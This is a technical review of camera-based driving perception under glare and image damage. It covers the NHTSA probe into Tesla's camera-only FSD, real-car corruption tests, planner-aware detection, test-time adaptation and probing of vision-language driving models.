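Tesla's critics see the loss of radar as the underlying problem. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla's engineers warned chief executive Elon Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but that he overruled them. Electrek does not name the engineers and has long criticised Tesla's approach.

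Radar has strong physical advantages over cameras in glare and fog. It supplies its own signal, so sun glare does not affect it, and its waves, which are a few millimetres long, pass through fog with little loss. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also works in the dark and gives a more detailed picture than ordinary radar. But fog and dust scatter laser light much as they scatter visible light, so lidar helps less than radar in those conditions.

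Musk's objections concern cost and conflicting information. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he says a Tesla costs perhaps a quarter or a fifth as much as a car from the robotaxi company Waymo, which uses what he calls an expensive sensor suite. He also compares cameras and neural networks to human eyes and brains and expects "the same strengths and weaknesses". The comparison supports the idea that cameras can be enough for driving, but human eyes also fail in glare and fog.

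The cost argument against lidar may be weakening. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, says that lidar costs thousands of yuan in China and that cars priced around 100,000 yuan now have it. It also summarises Musk's other objection, that contradictory data from several sensors confuse the system and create more risk than using a single type of sensor.

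In messages to Electrek, Musk said vision had become so good that adding radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek replied that high-resolution radar was already available.

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system weights it. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 1 metre in clear weather and 10 metres in glare, while a radar has a typical error of 3 metres in both. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each sensor is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its error. The table shows the resulting error for several methods.

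| Method | Error in clear weather | Error in glare |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Simple average of camera and radar | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Best weights for clear weather, never changed | 0.9 m | 9.0 m |
| Best weights for the current conditions | 0.9 m | 2.9 m |

Musk's argument holds for the simple average in clear weather, where adding the radar makes a good estimate worse. With suitable weights, adding the radar never makes the estimate worse. But if the system keeps its clear-weather weights in glare, the radar gets a weight of only 10% and barely improves the estimate. To adjust the weights, the system must first detect that the camera has become unreliable. A car with radar therefore needs degradation detection too. Radar alone was not enough in the cars that had it but failed to brake for reflective strips.

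### The radar document and the missing evidence

During the preliminary stage, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The letter makes 24 requests, including for related messages, test records and safety assessments. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss. Electrek may be right, but the title could also refer to a single incident or to an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected.

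Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes. The analysis was still under way in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it in connection with a new crash into a patrol car.

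The July letter also names two versions of Tesla's degradation detection, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the number of training images with fog, glare and dust, the decision thresholds, and the counts of correct and false alarms. Tesla therefore probably uses trained classifiers, perhaps similar to the one that Becker and colleagues compared with their own method. The public documents do not give their accuracy or decision thresholds, or show which version each crashed car had.

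They also contain no camera frames, confidence scores or layer responses from the nine crashes, so they cannot show which stage failed. The finding that FSD lost track of vehicles ahead implies that some record of detected vehicles exists, but such a record covers only the stages after the backbone. NHTSA's 24 requests include videos, vehicle logs and the path that the software planned in each crash, but do not specifically include the network's internal features. Even complete answers may therefore not show where the error began.

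## Damaged camera images tested on a real car

Investigators of the Tesla crashes could not compare them with how the same cars would have driven with a clear view. An experimenter can make that comparison by adding a known fault to a moving car's camera images. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a full-size car at the Technical University of Munich and the research institute fortiss. They used 72 corruptions (controlled, artificial degradations), 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar data. They applied each one to recordings first and then, if the software was fast enough, to the car on the road.

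### One street and one steering network

The car, a Volkswagen Passat estate, drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street. The street has three curves, no lane markings and no junctions, and parked cars partly block the right-hand lane. The camera tests on the road used a shorter stretch with two of the curves.

The camera system uses an end-to-end network that receives an image of the road and outputs a steering angle. The network has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and is modelled on a 2016 design called DAVE-2. The researchers trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street, with each image paired with a steering command.

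The test on recordings was open-loop, meaning the network's output did not affect what the camera saw next. The researchers corrupted a 128-second recording at five levels of severity and compared the network's steering with its steering on the clean version. They calculated the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences) and the largest single difference.

The road test was closed-loop, so a wrong steering command changed the next camera image. As the car drove, software between the camera and the network had 33 milliseconds to alter each frame. Artificial fog took 288 milliseconds and was not tested on the road, but 36 of the camera corruptions were fast enough. The researchers started each one at the highest severity and lowered the severity until the car completed the route.

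The failures fell into five types. An erratic start means the steering swings so violently that the drive cannot begin. Understeering means the car turns too little in a curve and drifts outwards, and oversteering means it turns too much. The other two types are leaving the road on a straight section and hitting an obstacle, typically a parked car.

### Where recordings and the road disagree

The table lists nine of the camera corruptions in order of average error on the recording. An error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, and an error of 0.80 to about 51 degrees.

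| Corruption | Mean squared error | Largest deviation | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | Collision at severity 5, finished at 4 |
| Colour removed | 0.12 | 129° | Finished at severity 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Oversteered at 3 to 5, finished at 2 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | Oversteered at 3 to 5, finished at 2 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 300° | Understeered at 5, finished at 4 |
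| Artificial edge lines | 0.65 | 182° | Finished at severity 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | Finished at severity 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 367° | Understeered at 3 to 5, finished at 2 |
| False colours | 1.76 | 387° | Collision at 3 to 5, finished at 2 |

A high-pass filter, which keeps sharp edges and removes gradual changes in brightness, barely affected steering on the recording, yet the car collided after 96% of the route. Raindrops caused eight times as much steering error as the filter on the recording, but the car finished the route at the highest severity. Sun glare was harmful in both tests, and on the road the car understeered about halfway along the route at each of the three highest severities.

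The colour and edge results concern low-level features directly. The car could drive on greyscale images but collided when the colours were wrong, perhaps because false colours produce misleading responses, while greyscale only removes some. It could also drive with extra edge lines in the images, so spurious responses in the early layers do not always cause driving failures.

Error on the recording still partly predicts failure on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the two across the combinations of corruption and severity. They also report that none of the five combinations with the largest error was among the five that failed most often, but this result is weak because they ran most combinations only once. Each of those failed either always or never, so dozens tie for the highest failure rate. The high-pass collision happened in a single run,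 near the end of the route, so it could have been partly chance.

### How a small steering error grows

In a recording, every frame is taken from where a competent driver had put the car, so a steering error of 18 degrees in one frame has no effect on the next. On the road, the same error turns the car and changes the next camera image.

Suppose the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel, and the axles are 2.8 metres apart. A constant error of 18 degrees turns the front wheels 1.2 degrees too far, which puts the car on a circle with a radius *R* of about 134 metres. After a distance *s*, it is off course by approximately

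sideways error = *s*² / (2*R*)

This comes to 0.37 metres after the car has travelled 10 metres and 1.5 metres after it has travelled 20, which takes 3.6 seconds. With parked cars in the lane, 1.5 metres is enough to cause a collision.

If the error instead switches between 18 degrees left and 18 degrees right with every frame, the mean squared error is the same, because squaring removes the sign. But the sign matters most on the road. When it alternates, the turns almost cancel, and after 20 metres the car is little more than a centimetre off course.

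A working network also steers back when the camera image shows that the car is off course. If it corrects by 30 degrees for each metre of offset, the correction balances a constant error of 18 degrees once the car is 0.6 metres off course. If glare also halves the correction for each metre, the balance point moves out to 1.2 metres. The further the car drifts, the less the view resembles the training images, so the correction may get worse. An open-loop test measures neither the drift nor the recovery, so it can make a corruption look less or more dangerous than it is.

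The measurements on the road only partly fit this explanation. With histogram equalisation, which redistributes brightness, the steering was less steady than with any other corruption, but the car finished, as it would if the errors mostly cancelled. With raindrops, the steering was smooth and the car averaged 1.11 metres from its normal path, as it might if the error were constant. However, the raindrops may not have pushed the car off course at all, because the same network averaged 1.18 metres with clean images on the longer route.

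### What a steering network leaves open

The camera half of the study has no detector, so we can't tell whether the network missed a parked car before hitting it. In one cluster of collisions, the car took a curve too wide, began to recover and still drifted into the parked cars. A network that represented those cars perfectly but misjudged the curve could have done the same. Lambertenghi and colleagues also did not record the early layers' responses, and they trained and tested on the same street, though in different seasons.

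Their lidar system does have an object list, but no learned low-level features. It removes the points on the ground, groups the rest by distance and draws a box around each group. A planner then steers around the boxes.

In this half of the study, the car did not always drive better when more objects were detected. One kind of noise left more than 90% of the detections in place at every severity, yet in one run the car collided after a tenth of the route. Randomly thinning the points removed up to 35% of the detections, but the car finished the route. During the drives, vehicles disappeared from the list of detections for a few frames and then returned. The researchers suspect that these gaps kept the planner from producing a stable path, much as gaps under flashing lights could keep a tracker from confirming a police car. An average over the whole drive barely reflects such gaps, because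 a car that disappears for half a second in a minute is still detected 99% of the time.

### Driving networks that also recognise objects

UniAD is closer to the systems this leaves out. It is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, but it has separate stages for detecting road users and predicting their movement. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested UniAD and five similar networks on damaged images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

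Path error is the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. Collision rate is how often the planned path would have hit something. Each table cell gives the path error in metres, then the collision rate in percent, at the highest severity.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 / 1.61 | 5.29 / 5.13 | 5.77 / 5.38 | 7.69 / 6.58 | 4.06 / 2.42 |
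| UniAD | 0.94 / 0.29 | 1.38 / 0.95 | 1.03 / 0.32 | 1.18 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.33 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 1.03 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.20 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.26 |

Fog and changed brightness hardly affected UniAD, while snow and noise more than tripled its collision rate. CoIRL-AD is more worrying because its collision rate nearly tripled in snow while its average path error rose by only one centimetre. Path error does not depend on what lies beside the road, so an error of half a metre towards a parked car counts the same as one of half a metre away from it.

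These tests are open-loop, meaning the recorded car did not follow the network's plan. The published results cover the planned paths but not the detections, so it is unclear from them how many of the extra collisions began with a missed object. Finding out would require damaged images, object labels and planned paths for the same scenes.

Public datasets of damaged images supply only some of the evidence that a test on a real car can provide. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) contains ten 4.3-second clips from roads in Michigan, each in a clean version and 60 damaged ones (12 kinds of damage, including glare, at five severities). Because the clean and damaged frames are aligned pixel for pixel, a researcher can compare a detector's output on both. The clips have no object labels, so an object that the detector misses even in the clean version goes unnoticed. Each clip also has a score for the health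 of the camera, but Aher calculates it from the kind and severity of the damage, not from the effect on a detector. Because the clips are recordings, a steering command cannot change what the later frames show.

### A miss that matters and a miss that is masked

Missing an object may not change the planner's decision, because many objects in view have no bearing on what the car should do next. The braking rule in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies only to objects in a corridor that extends 1.2 metres to each side of the car's centre line and 80 metres ahead. For each object, the planner calculates the deceleration the car needs to stop in time, and the largest value decides the action. If this value is below 1 m/s², the car keeps its speed. From 1 m/s² it slows down, and from 3.5 m/s² it brakes hard.

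For a stationary object at distance *d*, a car with speed *v* that is to stop two metres short of it needs

deceleration = *v*² / (2(*d* − 2))

A car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 4.2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian standing 25 metres ahead. The table gives the car's action with and without that pedestrian in the object list.

| Scene | Pedestrian detected | Pedestrian missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, nothing else | Brake hard | Keep speed |
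| Pedestrian in the lane, van detected at 60 m | Brake hard | Slow down |
| Pedestrian in the lane, cyclist stopped and detected at 20 m | Brake hard | Brake hard |
| Pedestrian three metres to the side | Keep speed | Keep speed |

The missed detection is the same in every row. It is dangerous in the first row, partly compensated for in the second, and masked in the last two, where the car behaves correctly even though its object list is wrong.

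The missed detection in the fourth row could be dangerous if the pedestrian is moving. If they walk towards the road at 1.5 m/s, they reach the corridor after 1.2 seconds, when the car is about eight metres away and cannot stop in time. In a single-frame test, this miss is classed as harmless, but a planner that predicts movement would have needed the detection from the start.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, consider a planner that scores every possible action and picks the one with the highest score. For such a planner, a perception error matters only to the extent that it changes the differences between scores. Some errors change none of these differences, and others even favour the correct action.

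Most errors in recorded driving seem to be harmless. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran one detector on the same images at low and at higher resolution and passed both object lists to a braking rule. The higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Depending on the dataset and the planner, between 34% and 62% of the changes made the decision worse. In one frame, the higher resolution recovered a missed bus in the car's path, and the car slowed down as it should. In another, it recovered a bus beside the path but placed it in the lane, because estimating distance from a single camera is imprecise, and the car braked hard unnecessarily.

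*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a modular driving system in the CARLA simulator and found that an average of 3% to 19% of perception errors led to a failure such as a collision. The share was higher for large errors alone. Some errors are masked, meaning they don't lead to a failure. In the paper's example, the system misses a distant vehicle whose position has no effect on the car's path.

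*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment and gives three reasons for such resilience. The researchers injected 5,000 random computer faults into driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu over several weeks, and none endangered the simulated car. The systems recalculated everything many times a second, so a brief fault had little time to affect the car, filters smoothed out sudden jumps, and most scenes had nothing nearby to hit. When the researchers instead searched for the worst moments to inject faults, they found 460 faults that created a hazard, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

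Only some of this protection extends to glare. Smoothing helps with a flipped bit because the error is gone at the next calculation, but it does not help with low sun, which stays in the picture for as long as the car drives towards it.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of error duration in 18,356 simulated crossings. A car without right of way had to find a gap between five others, and in about half the runs the researchers falsified its object list. Removing vehicles from the list raised the odds of a collision about fivefold, from a base of roughly one in a hundred, and adding nonexistent ones about doubled them. Errors that lasted the whole run raised the odds 3.9 times, and intermittent errors 2.3 times. When an error had only a 1% or 5% chance of occurring, the odds did not change significantly.

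The effect also depended on which vehicle was hidden or invented. Errors involving the first car in the row raised the odds sixfold, while those involving the third reduced them to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the timing of that particular crossing. They also report that the errors brought the car about 1.6 metres closer to other vehicles, but this figure is doubtful because it was just as large at a probability of 1%, when many of the runs contained no error. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs.

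### Asking the planner where to look

Cong and colleagues have the car look more closely at the parts of an image that could change its action. The car first runs its detector on a small, coarse version of the image, and the planner chooses an action. The software then adds imaginary objects to the detector's list, at many points on the road, and checks whether each would change the action. Where one would, the detector examines that part of the image again at higher resolution. The software also rechecks the detections that justify the current action, since one of them may be false. If the action changes, the process starts again.

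The coarse image alone led to the same action as the full high-resolution image in 79% to 93% of frames, depending on the dataset. The additional checks raised this to about 98%, using roughly a quarter of the pixels. The gain was largest in frames where the object that should have decided the action went undetected in the coarse image. In those frames, the method chose the right action 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for a moderately sharper image of the whole scene.

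The researchers also used the rule to control the brakes in CARLA, on 155 routes with three runs each. Preventable collisions happened in 0.4% of the runs, compared with 1.5% for the coarse image and 1.1% for the full image. Unnecessary hard braking fell by about a quarter.

All these misses came from low resolution, so a second look at a sharper crop can correct them. A sharper crop adds no information where glare has pushed a pedestrian and the background to the same maximum pixel value. The probing would still be useful there, because it identifies the places where missing an object would be dangerous. A planner could slow the car if flare covers one of those places. Cong and colleagues did not test this.

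### Retraining on corrupted images

Lambertenghi and colleagues also used their corruptions to repair the steering network. They made one damaged copy of every training image, with a random corruption at a random severity, and trained the network further on both the clean and damaged images. They then tested in real bad weather. Each network drove the full 450 metres three times in each condition.

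| Condition | Original network finished | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With real sun shining into the camera, the original network crashed on every run, twice within the first 14% of the route. The difference between the networks is far too large to be due to chance. It is rare evidence that training on artificially damaged images prepares a network for real damage, even though many of the artificial corruptions, such as zigzag lines and false colours, look like nothing that happens to a camera on the road.

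A manufacturer that relied on the simulated raindrop test would have approved a network that could not drive in real rain. The original network coped with simulated drops at the highest severity on the shorter route, but it failed in all three runs with real drops. Either the simulation was too mild or the rest of the street was harder.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on corrupted images. The retrained network had more training overall, and it kept closer to its normal path in good weather too (1.02 metres away on average, against 1.18). A third network with the same amount of extra training on clean images would have separated the two effects. Every drive took place on the street where the network had learned to steer, so it is unknown whether the retraining would help on other streets.

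### Adapting while driving

A network that adapts during use adjusts itself to the images it is receiving, so nobody has to anticipate the kind of damage, as they must for retraining. This is risky because the network has no correct answers to learn from. The image classifier described earlier lost nearly all its accuracy when all its layers adapted in this way.

Fang and colleagues therefore change very little. Their method adjusts only the numbers that rescale features in some of the network's normalisation layers, on average about 0.01% of all its parameters. After each frame it tries to reduce the sum of two quantities. One is the uncertainty of the detections. For a score *q* this is

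uncertainty = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)

which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The other is the squared distance between where the network had predicted the car would be by now and where it actually is.

To limit the damage from a bad adjustment, the method keeps new parameter values close to a running average of past ones. It then repeats the earlier prediction with the new values and discards the change if the result is no closer to the car's actual position.

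Under heavy noise, adaptation on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.95% to 0.72%, still well above the 0.29% for clean images. Both quantities were necessary, since with only the position check, UniAD's paths improved but its collision rate rose slightly. Without the rule for discarding bad changes, the collision rate was also slightly higher than with no adaptation.

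A weakness of reducing uncertainty is that it can lower the score of a real object. The van in low sun had a score of 0.45, for an uncertainty of 0.69. A score of either 0.8 or 0.2 would lower the uncertainty to 0.50. Because 0.45 is below 0.5, lowering the score slightly reduces uncertainty, while raising it slightly does the opposite. This part of the method, on its own, would therefore tend to make the detector miss the van with high confidence. Since all objects share the adjusted parameters, clearer objects nearby might raise the van's score again, but this isn't guaranteed.

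Speed is a smaller problem. On a data-centre graphics card, the adjustment took 20 milliseconds per frame on average and 47 milliseconds for UniAD. It would probably take longer on a car's computer.

The position check compares the car's predicted position with its actual one. In the nuScenes recordings, a competent driver was driving, so every comparison gave the network a hint about the right path. When a car drives itself, its actual position depends on the network's own plan. If glare leads the network to plan a path into the wrong lane and the car follows it precisely, the two positions agree and the check corrects nothing. Fang and colleagues describe one closed-loop simulator drive in which another vehicle cut in on a car controlled by UniAD with corrupted images. The two vehicles collided side to side without adaptation, but the car finished the route with it.

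## Loss of visual detail inside vision-language driving models

UniAD plans its path without language. Other driving systems are built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Developers hope its broad training will help in situations that are rare in driving data. General knowledge might also help with damaged images, if knowing what streets usually contain can make up for an object's lost outline.

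### From picture to answer

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence of units, called tokens, and uses the last token to choose the next word. To drive, the model can write a path as coordinates, choose an action such as slowing down, or pass its internal results to a separate network that generates the path.

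Glare and darkness affect the encoder, just as they affect a detector's backbone. Detail can also be lost before encoding, when some models shrink large images, and after it, when the projector usually outputs only a quarter as many lists of numbers as it receives.

General knowledge can help a model interpret weak evidence, such as when it makes the reasonable guess that a pale rectangle seen through glare at a junction is a vehicle. But if the glare removes all trace of what is there, an empty lane is as plausible as a van, and the model cannot use its knowledge of streets to tell which is present. Pathak and colleagues similarly found that rewording the prompts hardly helped the detectors they tested on damaged images.

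### Pairs of images that differ in one thing

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) traces where visual information disappears in five models. The models have 2.1 to 3.8 billion parameters and were chosen because a car's computer cannot run much larger ones. One of them, DriveFusionQA, had extra training on driving.

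The researchers used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one concept. For presence, they included or left out a pedestrian or a traffic barrier. For count, they showed zero to four pedestrians or barriers. For spatial relation, they changed which of a truck's blinkers was on, or which side of the road a pedestrian walked on. For orientation, they showed a pedestrian or a bicycle heading left or right.

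While the models answered questions about these images, the researchers recorded each layer's activations, the numbers it outputs. For every layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates

*z* = *w* · *f* + *b*

where *f* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a learned constant. For a question with two answers, the sign of *z* gives the probe's answer. Since the images in a set differ only in the concept, a probe that succeeds on new images must have picked up a trace of it. Most of the test images came from a simulated town that the probes had not trained on.

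The researchers averaged the activations over all patches to save storage. Averaging discards position, so a pedestrian on the left and one on the right can produce the same result. They therefore also trained probes for spatial relation and orientation on separate averages for the left and right parts of the image.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the model, then from a probe on the last token in the model's last layer. The objects were 5 metres away, except in the fourth row, where the pedestrian was 10 metres away.

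| Question | Chance | Ovis2.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | DriveFusionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 50 | 99 / 100 | 87 / 95 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
| How many barrels? | 20 | 87 / 98 | 74 / 96 | 88 / 98 | 82 / 97 |
| Which blinker is on? | 50 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 89 |
| Which side is the pedestrian on? | 50 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 63 / 99 |
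| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50 | 50 / 65 | 53 / 63 | 45 / 61 | 50 / 67 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 50 | 49 / 84 | 50 / 79 | 40 / 75 | 50 / 79 |

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing on the blinkers and little better on the pedestrian's direction. The probes showed a difference between these failures that the answers alone would not reveal. The last layer contained nearly perfect information about the blinkers but little about the direction.

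Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure when a linear probe cannot read the necessary information from the last layer, and a cognitive failure when the probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly. A better encoder might fix perceptual failures, while cognitive failures call for better training in connecting visual features with words. The bicycle question falls between the two, since the probes were right 75% to 87% of the time across all the models but the models' answers were no better than chance.

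Visual information can be lost after the encoder, so the word "perceptual" can mislead. At 5 metres, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL still held some information about the pedestrian's direction when the probe received the left and right parts separately, but the language model did not carry it through to the last token. InternVL3.5 lost much of the information about direction in the projector.

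Two further results support the idea of cognitive failure. The model VST answered 81% of the blinker questions correctly when trained with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and 58% without it, although probes scored at least 98% on both versions. The extra training evidently improved how the model used the information. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the blinkers fell from 100% to 52% when the researchers left out the list of possible answers and compared the probabilities of "left" and "right" directly. Its encoder processes the picture without the question, so the encoder cannot have caused the drop.

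Competition between similar words may explain some of these failures. Suppose a model gives "One" a probability of 0.35, "Two" 0.30, and two other spellings of "two" 0.15 each. It answers "One", even though the three spellings of "two" have a total probability of 0.60. A simple classifier that took several such variants into account closed most of the gap between model and probe in many cases, but did not help at all in others.

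In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 6,650 questions about street photographs. They analysed the results of two Qwen models in detail, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and found that how well the models recognised objects correlated only weakly with how well they chose the right action.

### The effect of distance

Theodoridis and colleagues repeated every test with the object at up to 50 metres. They report these results as accuracy corrected for guessing:

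corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 75% on a question with two answers therefore becomes 50%.

Probes in the middle and late layers of the encoders detected a pedestrian or barrel almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covered 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920-by-1080 image and a barrel 34 by 43. Finer details were lost at shorter distances. From 20 metres onwards, the encoders kept too little information for the language model to determine which blinker was on, and almost none about which way a bicycle was facing. A driver travelling at 50 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop, so a model with this limit would detect which way a truck was signalling only when it was too late to stop.

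The language model made up for part of the loss. In Ovis2.5, the corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between its first and last layers. These layers cannot add information about the picture, but they can use the question to combine faint evidence from many patches into a form that a probe can detect. Distant objects were still harder to detect than near ones.

All these images were clear and most showed daylight, so the study measures how detail is lost with distance, not with glare or darkness. The same method, applied to pairs of images with and without a pedestrian under flare, would show at which stage the trace of the pedestrian disappears.

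### Information that a model does not use

A probe can find information that the model does not use in its answer. To check for this, Theodoridis and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the direction a probe had learned while the models described an image. If a model uses that direction, its description should change. For probes of an object's presence, the description changed in at least 94% of valid cases, omitting a pedestrian or barrel but otherwise staying accurate. The shift did not have the expected effect for probes of a pedestrian's or bicycle's orientation.

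DriveFusionQA shows why probe results should be checked by shifting the activations. A probe could read the number of pedestrians from the model's last token with 82% accuracy, but shifting the activations changed the number in only 3 of 38 descriptions. Even this check was lenient, because the researchers tried five shift strengths per image and counted a success if any worked. A low probe score is also ambiguous, since averaging over patches may have removed the information, or the layer may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

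### Corruptions that barely change the path

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested planned paths instead of answers. They damaged images from 250 recorded nuScenes drives in six ways, at three levels of severity. Their own model, RoboDriveVLM, also receives lidar and radar data, drawn as overhead pictures of the scene. They rebuilt two earlier designs, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same underlying vision-language model. The table gives the average path error in metres over the next three seconds.

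| Model | Clean | Darkness | Brightness | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language model) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

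When RoboDriveVLM used all its sensors, its error rose by no more than three centimetres under any corruption except darkness. The increase in darkness came mainly from the most severe level, where the error was 0.91 metres, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 metres at the two milder levels. The camera-only version had an error of 0.89 metres at the most severe level, so lidar did not help, even though the researchers had not corrupted the lidar data.

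Liao and colleagues conclude, largely from collision rates, that driving models with language are more robust to damaged images. Motion blur raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18%, while OpenEMMA's fell from 0.58% to 0.54%. But OpenEMMA's rate on clean images was already higher than UniAD's in darkness, brightness or fog, and damaged images may make less difference to a model that already plans poorly on clean ones.

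OpenEMMA's error rose from 0.95 metres in the clean test to between 1.07 and 1.11 metres for every image corruption at every severity. When the researchers damaged the text prompt instead, it was between 1.06 and 1.10 metres. Because mild rain, deep darkness and spelling errors all had nearly the same effect, the small rise probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the clean test ran.

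### A robust model or an unused image

If a model's planned path hardly changes when the image is damaged, the model may have recognised the scene anyway, or it may have planned from the car's own motion and made little use of the image. OpenEMMA fits the second explanation well because it receives five seconds of past speed and curvature along with a single image. RoboDriveVLM does not fit it, because deep darkness more than doubled its error.

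Average path error is a poor way to distinguish these explanations. If a driver travelling at 36 km/h usually slows gently, at 0.2 m/s², a planner that continues at constant speed is wrong by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres after one, two and three seconds, or 0.47 metres on average. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s² for an obstacle in one frame out of 100, the planner's average error in that frame is 9.2 metres. The planner would have hit every obstacle, but its average error over all frames rises only to 0.55 metres.

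Removing the image is a more direct test. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front-view image and text describing the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. On nuScenes recordings, the path error rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres without the image.

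In a closed-loop simulator, the same change lowered the safety score by 15%, and in one example the car no longer slowed for a stationary vehicle. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% instead of removing it lowered the score by 32%, so a degraded image was worse than no image. The model evidently uses the image and can be misled by a bad one. But it does not use the image well, because it collided in 77% of the scenarios even with a clear view.

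*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with tests of the planned path in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes down its reasoning before a separate network generates the path. In pairs of simulated scenes with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane, a linear probe ranked the obstacle scene above the empty one with a probability of 0.998. Yet 58% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. At 8 to 12 metres, every scene produced some colliding paths.

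The researchers then removed one input at a time. In unusual situations such as roadworks, removing the car's past motion changed the planned distance along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The image mattered much more for steering. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also found that the same model's paths depended on both the image and past motion, while contradictory written reasons hardly changed them. The model therefore does use the images, but the speed it plans depends mostly on how fast the car was already going.

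Alpamayo-1.5 was able to brake, however. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and nudged the path generator towards stopping short of it, without retraining the model, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58% to 15%. At new locations, a position estimated from the model's own visual features worked nearly as well, with 12% of paths hitting the obstacle compared with 6% for the exact position. The estimate did not carry over to a second simulator, where it did not reliably distinguish a stopped car ahead from a moving one.

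### A driving score that rewarded blind planners

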